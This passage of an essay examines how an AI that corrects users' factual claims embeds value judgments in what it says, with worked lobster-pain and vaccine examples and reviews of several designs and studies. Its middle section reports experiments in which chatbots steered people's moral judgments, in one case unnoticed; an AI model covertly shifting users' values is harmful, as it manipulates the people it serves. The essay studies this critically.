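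The danger for a fact-correcting AI is greatest when the fact it states contains a value judgment. If the AI says that boiling lobsters is inhumane and the user concludes that it is wrong, the AI has supplied most of the moral conclusion. *Towards a direct role for values in the heart of science* suggests that value judgments may legitimately help support the ethical part of a mixed claim. That seems right, since evidence about lobsters alone can't support that part. But an AI that states a mixed claim must then defend a moral judgment, which a fact-correcting AI is supposed to avoid making.

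Research that uses values can still avoid a vicious circle. Anderson (2004), in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, argues that values do harm when they "drive inquiry to a predetermined conclusion". Her example is research on divorce. Some researchers see divorce as a trauma and a loss, so they look for damage. A feminist team led by Abigail Stewart considered that it might also be an opportunity for personal growth, so they collected facts such as income and also asked divorced people how they felt about their lives. Seventy percent of the women judged that their personalities had improved since the divorce. Many had less money but were pleased with their finances because they now controlled them.

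Both ways of thinking about divorce contain values, but neither guarantees what researchers will find. Anderson faults the researcher Judith Wallerstein for how she found her cases, not for having values. Wallerstein worked with people in a clinic, who are more likely than most to be coping badly, while Stewart's team found its cases in court records.

By this standard, an AI may look into lobster pain because suffering matters, as long as it would report evidence against pain just as readily. An AI that searched only for studies that found pain would repeat Wallerstein's mistake. The standard is harder to apply to emphasis, because no experiment could show that the AI was wrong to mention the pain first.

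### A robustness test

Developers can find out how much an AI's choices matter in a particular case by changing them. They write down the user's argument, list the defensible options for each choice, and see what the user would conclude under every combination. If the conclusion never changes, it doesn't matter which values guided the choices.

Suppose a cook says, "Lobsters cannot feel pain, so boiling them alive is not wrong." The AI thinks there is a 70% chance that they do feel pain. The cook would give up her view if she came to believe that lobsters probably feel pain and that she had a practical way to avoid causing it. (The cook and the 70% are invented.) The AI has two options for each of three choices, which makes eight combinations:

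| Evidential threshold | Wording | Other fact mentioned | Does the cook keep her view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, so no correction | Either | Either | Yes (4 combinations) |
| 0.5 | "Lobsters exhibit nociception" | Either | Yes (2 combinations) |
| 0.5 | "Lobsters probably feel pain" | Humane killing is complicated and sometimes expensive | Yes |
| 0.5 | "Lobsters probably feel pain" | A competent cook can kill one with a knife in ten seconds | No |

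She changes her mind in one case out of eight, so the result is far from robust. But the problem is smaller than it looks in the table, because epistemic values rule out some of the options. The word "nociception" would probably mislead her, and saying nothing would hide a 70% chance that she is wrong. If the AI states the probability in plain words and mentions both the knife and the cost, she will probably give up her view.

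The developers can then vary the remaining choices. The same evidence about lobsters gave a 60% or an 86% probability of pain, depending on the starting assumptions. Either figure would persuade this cook, who only needs to think pain more likely than not, but only the higher one would persuade a cook who wanted to be 80% sure. Whether a correction is robust therefore depends on the user as well as on the claim.

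Now take "Vaccines cause autism, so vaccinating a child is wrong." Researchers in several countries have compared large groups of vaccinated and unvaccinated children and found no higher rate of autism among the vaccinated. Suppose this evidence makes it 99.9% likely that the speaker is wrong about autism. By the threshold formula, the AI should stay silent only if a wrong correction would be more than 999 times as bad as a missed one. A wrong correction might lead parents to give their child a vaccine that causes autism, while a missed one might leave a child unprotected against measles, which can kill. People could compare these harms in many ways, but hardly anyone would judge the first to be 999 times as bad as the second.

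The other choices matter just as little. The user has already stated the false claim, so the AI doesn't have to search for a relevant fact. It could add that measles is dangerous or that vaccines have rare side effects, and the claim about autism would still be false. "Vaccines do not cause autism" and "vaccinated children are no likelier to be autistic" correct the same mistake. A utilitarian and a defender of parents' rights could both accept that correction and still disagree about compulsory vaccination. The user might also have another reason to refuse vaccines, which the correction wouldn't address.

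Even here, the wording can express a value judgment. "There is no risk of autism" implies that autism is a harm, which many autistic people dispute. That might influence what a reader thinks of autism, but whether vaccines cause autism doesn't depend on it.

The test is seriously limited because developers can vary only the options they think of. In 1927 an AI that trusted the experts could have varied its threshold, selection and wording within the range that educated people found reasonable, and still told users every time that feeble-mindedness was hereditary. Although failing the test shows that the user's conclusion depends on the AI's choices, passing it doesn't show that the correction is free of shared mistakes. Anderson's criterion helps to distinguish corrections that rest on such mistakes from those that don't. The vaccine studies could have found more autism among vaccinated children,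 and people who expected that result would have publicised it. In the research on feeble-mindedness, the answer was partly built into the category, since officials could put women they disapproved of into it.

### How far built-in values reach users

These circles would matter less if people ignored an AI's values. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that they don't.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One reasoned as a utilitarian, and the other as a deontologist, who judges acts by moral rules such as not harming people. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them once more without a chatbot.

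In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone produces a better outcome overall, so the two moral theories disagree. In the other ten it doesn't, so both theories reject the harm. This lets researchers estimate two separate tendencies:

utilitarian score = (share of harms rejected when both theories reject them) − (share rejected when the theories disagree)

deontological score = (share rejected when the theories disagree) / (1 − utilitarian score)

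If someone rejects nine of the ten harms that both theories reject, and five of the ten that the theories disagree about, their utilitarian score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and their deontological score is 0.5 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83.

People moved towards the outlook of the chatbot they talked to. The table shows how far apart the two groups were, in standard deviations. The groups hardly differed before the conversations.

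| Score | Just after the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological (higher in the group with the deontological chatbot) | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian (higher in the group with the utilitarian chatbot) | 0.98 | 0.73 |

These differences are large, and much of each one lasted. Lyu and colleagues take their persistence as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

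In the second experiment, 274 Americans, including a new control group that used no chatbot, gave their views on 11 new policies, such as compulsory organ donation. The deontological chatbot raised deontological scores by 0.77 standard deviations compared with the control group, and the utilitarian one raised utilitarian scores by 0.67. People whose deontological scores had risen were less willing to vote for all 11 policies, though the chatbot had never mentioned those policies. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect. The evidence for an effect on policy views is weaker than the evidence for the shift in scores, because it relies partly on a correlation between people's scores and their opinions.

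*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports similar persistence in a smaller study of 53 people. On a nine-point scale of immorality, the chatbot that pushed for stricter judgments raised the average rating from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 about two weeks later. The chatbot that pushed for leniency lowered the average from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 at the follow-up. Participants found these chatbots no more convincing than a control chatbot that avoided moral topics, so they apparently didn't notice the influence. One weakness of the design is that the chatbots always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but the researchers report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation.

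*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma influenced users whether or not it came with a reason. Some users may therefore treat a correction as a hint about the right verdict. A cook who hears about lobster pain from the AI might conclude that it disapproves of boiling lobsters, and defer to it.

These studies bear only indirectly on fact correction. Lyu and colleagues gave their chatbots explicit moral outlooks, and the chatbot in the smaller study had instructions to change people's ratings. The chatbots in both studies discussed right and wrong openly. In JANUS, a goal changed how models ordered and worded a fixed set of facts, but nobody measured whether this changed readers' moral views. The chatbot experiments show that people can absorb a moral outlook that a chatbot argues for, but not how much they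 would absorb from an AI that stated only facts and whose values influenced only which facts it chose.

### Letting the user's values decide

Giubilini and Savulescu would answer by letting the user's values determine these choices. They would then not depend on the AI's own morality, so premise 3 would no longer matter.

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, object that people don't have a stable set of values to enter into the AI. Their judgments vary with framing and recent experience. Watching the video of George Floyd's murder could change what someone thinks about justice. Users are never free of such influences, so they can never simply report their true values. A cook who has just seen a film of a lobster boiling might give the AI quite different instructions from one who has just had dinner with a fishing family.

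This objection is stronger against an advisor that stores a user's values for years than against an AI that asks about them in each conversation. But O'Neill and colleagues point out that other people's values would still shape the system, because its designers must choose how to format and order what it presents. Users couldn't trace all these influences or check whether the system was really following their values.

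Liu and colleagues also expect people to accept advice that suits them and reject the rest. A system that learned from these reactions would offer more of what each user already liked, and they warn that it could become a kind of "self-reinforcing cheerleading". They add that users need a standard for telling good moral advice from bad, and that anyone who already has one hardly needs the advice. This last objection matters less for fact correction, because a user can check a factual claim about lobsters without already knowing whether boiling them is wrong.

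The deeper difficulty is that the facts that might improve a person's values are now chosen according to those same values. This does no harm to a cook who cares about animals and wrongly believes that lobsters feel nothing, since her concern for animals is a reason to correct her. It fails for someone who gives animals no weight, because their values provide no such reason. O'Neill and colleagues warn that if a person's core values are badly misguided, helping them follow those values more closely may make them morally worse.

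### Keeping to common ground

The AI could instead make only the choices that rival moral views agree on. It would warn about the spoiled lobster because everybody wants to avoid food poisoning, and correct the claim that vaccines cause autism because no moral view depends on it.

If the AI mentions only the facts that every moral view would pick, it may have little left to say. When the utilitarian, the rights theorist and the defender of tradition each picked three of the eight facts about killing lobsters, no fact was on all three lists. If the AI considered only the utilitarian and the rights theorist, it could mention the evidence of sentience, which both picked. But leaving out the defender of tradition is a moral decision. If the AI instead mentioned every fact that anyone picked, it would mention all eight and still have to decide which to put first.

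Liu and colleagues raise a similar problem for the advisor's moral filters. Few principles hold without exception, and writing in the exceptions means taking a side on moral questions. For example, "avoid racial discrimination" seems widely shared, but it could conflict with a user's wish to favour minority-owned businesses, and "avoid all violence" would rule out tackling an armed attacker.

Keeping to common ground protects users from a developer's eccentric opinions, which matters a good deal. But if every view the AI consults undervalues lobsters, the AI will treat undervaluing them as neutral.

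### Asking questions instead

*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) develops a design that Lara first worked out with Jan Deckers. The assistant, SocrAI, asks users for their own answer to a moral problem and then questions it, as Socrates did. It might ask what evidence supports a claim, what a word means, or whether two judgments are consistent. Its developers would give it standards of good reasoning but no moral theory, and users would learn to decide better without the assistant.

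The design does well on a problem that O'Neill and colleagues raise about advice. In their example, Flora visits her grandmother, who has cooked her chicken. If Flora eats it only because an assistant told her to, she may never recognise that accepting the meal shows respect, and will be no better at judging the next case. Questions could lead her to find that reason herself.

Critics might ask how anyone could tell that SocrAI had improved a user without a moral standard to measure against. Lara replies that many widely held moral views would fail tests of consistency, clarity and factual support. That is plausible, and the view that boiling lobsters is fine because they can't feel pain might well fail. But someone who consistently gives lobsters no moral weight would pass the tests.

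Like facts, questions direct attention. "How long does the lobster take to die?" and "Who depends on this fishery?" are both reasonable, but a cook may reach different conclusions depending on which comes first.

Lara's standards aren't purely procedural either. SocrAI would use virtual reality to help users imagine how others think and feel, and Lara holds that moral values must be justifiable from a standpoint that gives equal consideration to everyone's interests. Someone has to decide whether "everyone" includes lobsters, and whether the virtual reality should show a lobster being boiled or the home life of a fishing family.

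### Adjusting beliefs from within

The boldest reply is to accept the circularity. Nobody can check their moral beliefs without relying on some of them, so people use some to examine others and revise whichever fit badly. On this view, an AI that relies on human morality to improve it is doing what every moral reformer has done.

Anderson's work supports this by showing how facts can influence values as well as the reverse. She imagines Diane, who enters politics expecting to love it and finds that the backbiting and fundraising make her miserable. Her misery is evidence that this career isn't good for her, and she would be dogmatic to ignore it. Anderson thinks values guide inquiry legitimately when people are willing to revise them in light of such evidence. An AI might choose facts by ordinary human standards, and those facts might lead its users to reject some of the standards. For example,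 many people who think only mammals matter could change their minds after learning what octopuses do when injured.

The objection is that beliefs can become more coherent without becoming truer. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model compared its own arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded those it judged better. Before training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict on ambiguous moral questions 14.3% of the time. After training, this fell to 6.6%.

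Its judgment didn't improve to match. When it heard a dispute from each person's point of view, it sided with the person telling the story both times about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%). It accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

This is only one small model, and giving the same verdict in either order is a minimal kind of coherence, much less than a person achieves by testing moral beliefs against new facts. But the model had only its own judgments to learn from, and an AI that checked its choice of facts only against its other moral beliefs would be in much the same position. It would also need to check that choice against something that could surprise it, as politics surprised Diane.

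Users' reactions might help show whether the AI chose the right facts to mention. If many cooks who learned about lobster pain later said they wished they had known sooner, that would be some evidence that the AI was right to mention it. But cooks who never heard about the pain could not report that regret, so developers could get this evidence about facts the AI's values ranked low only if the AI sometimes mentioned them anyway.
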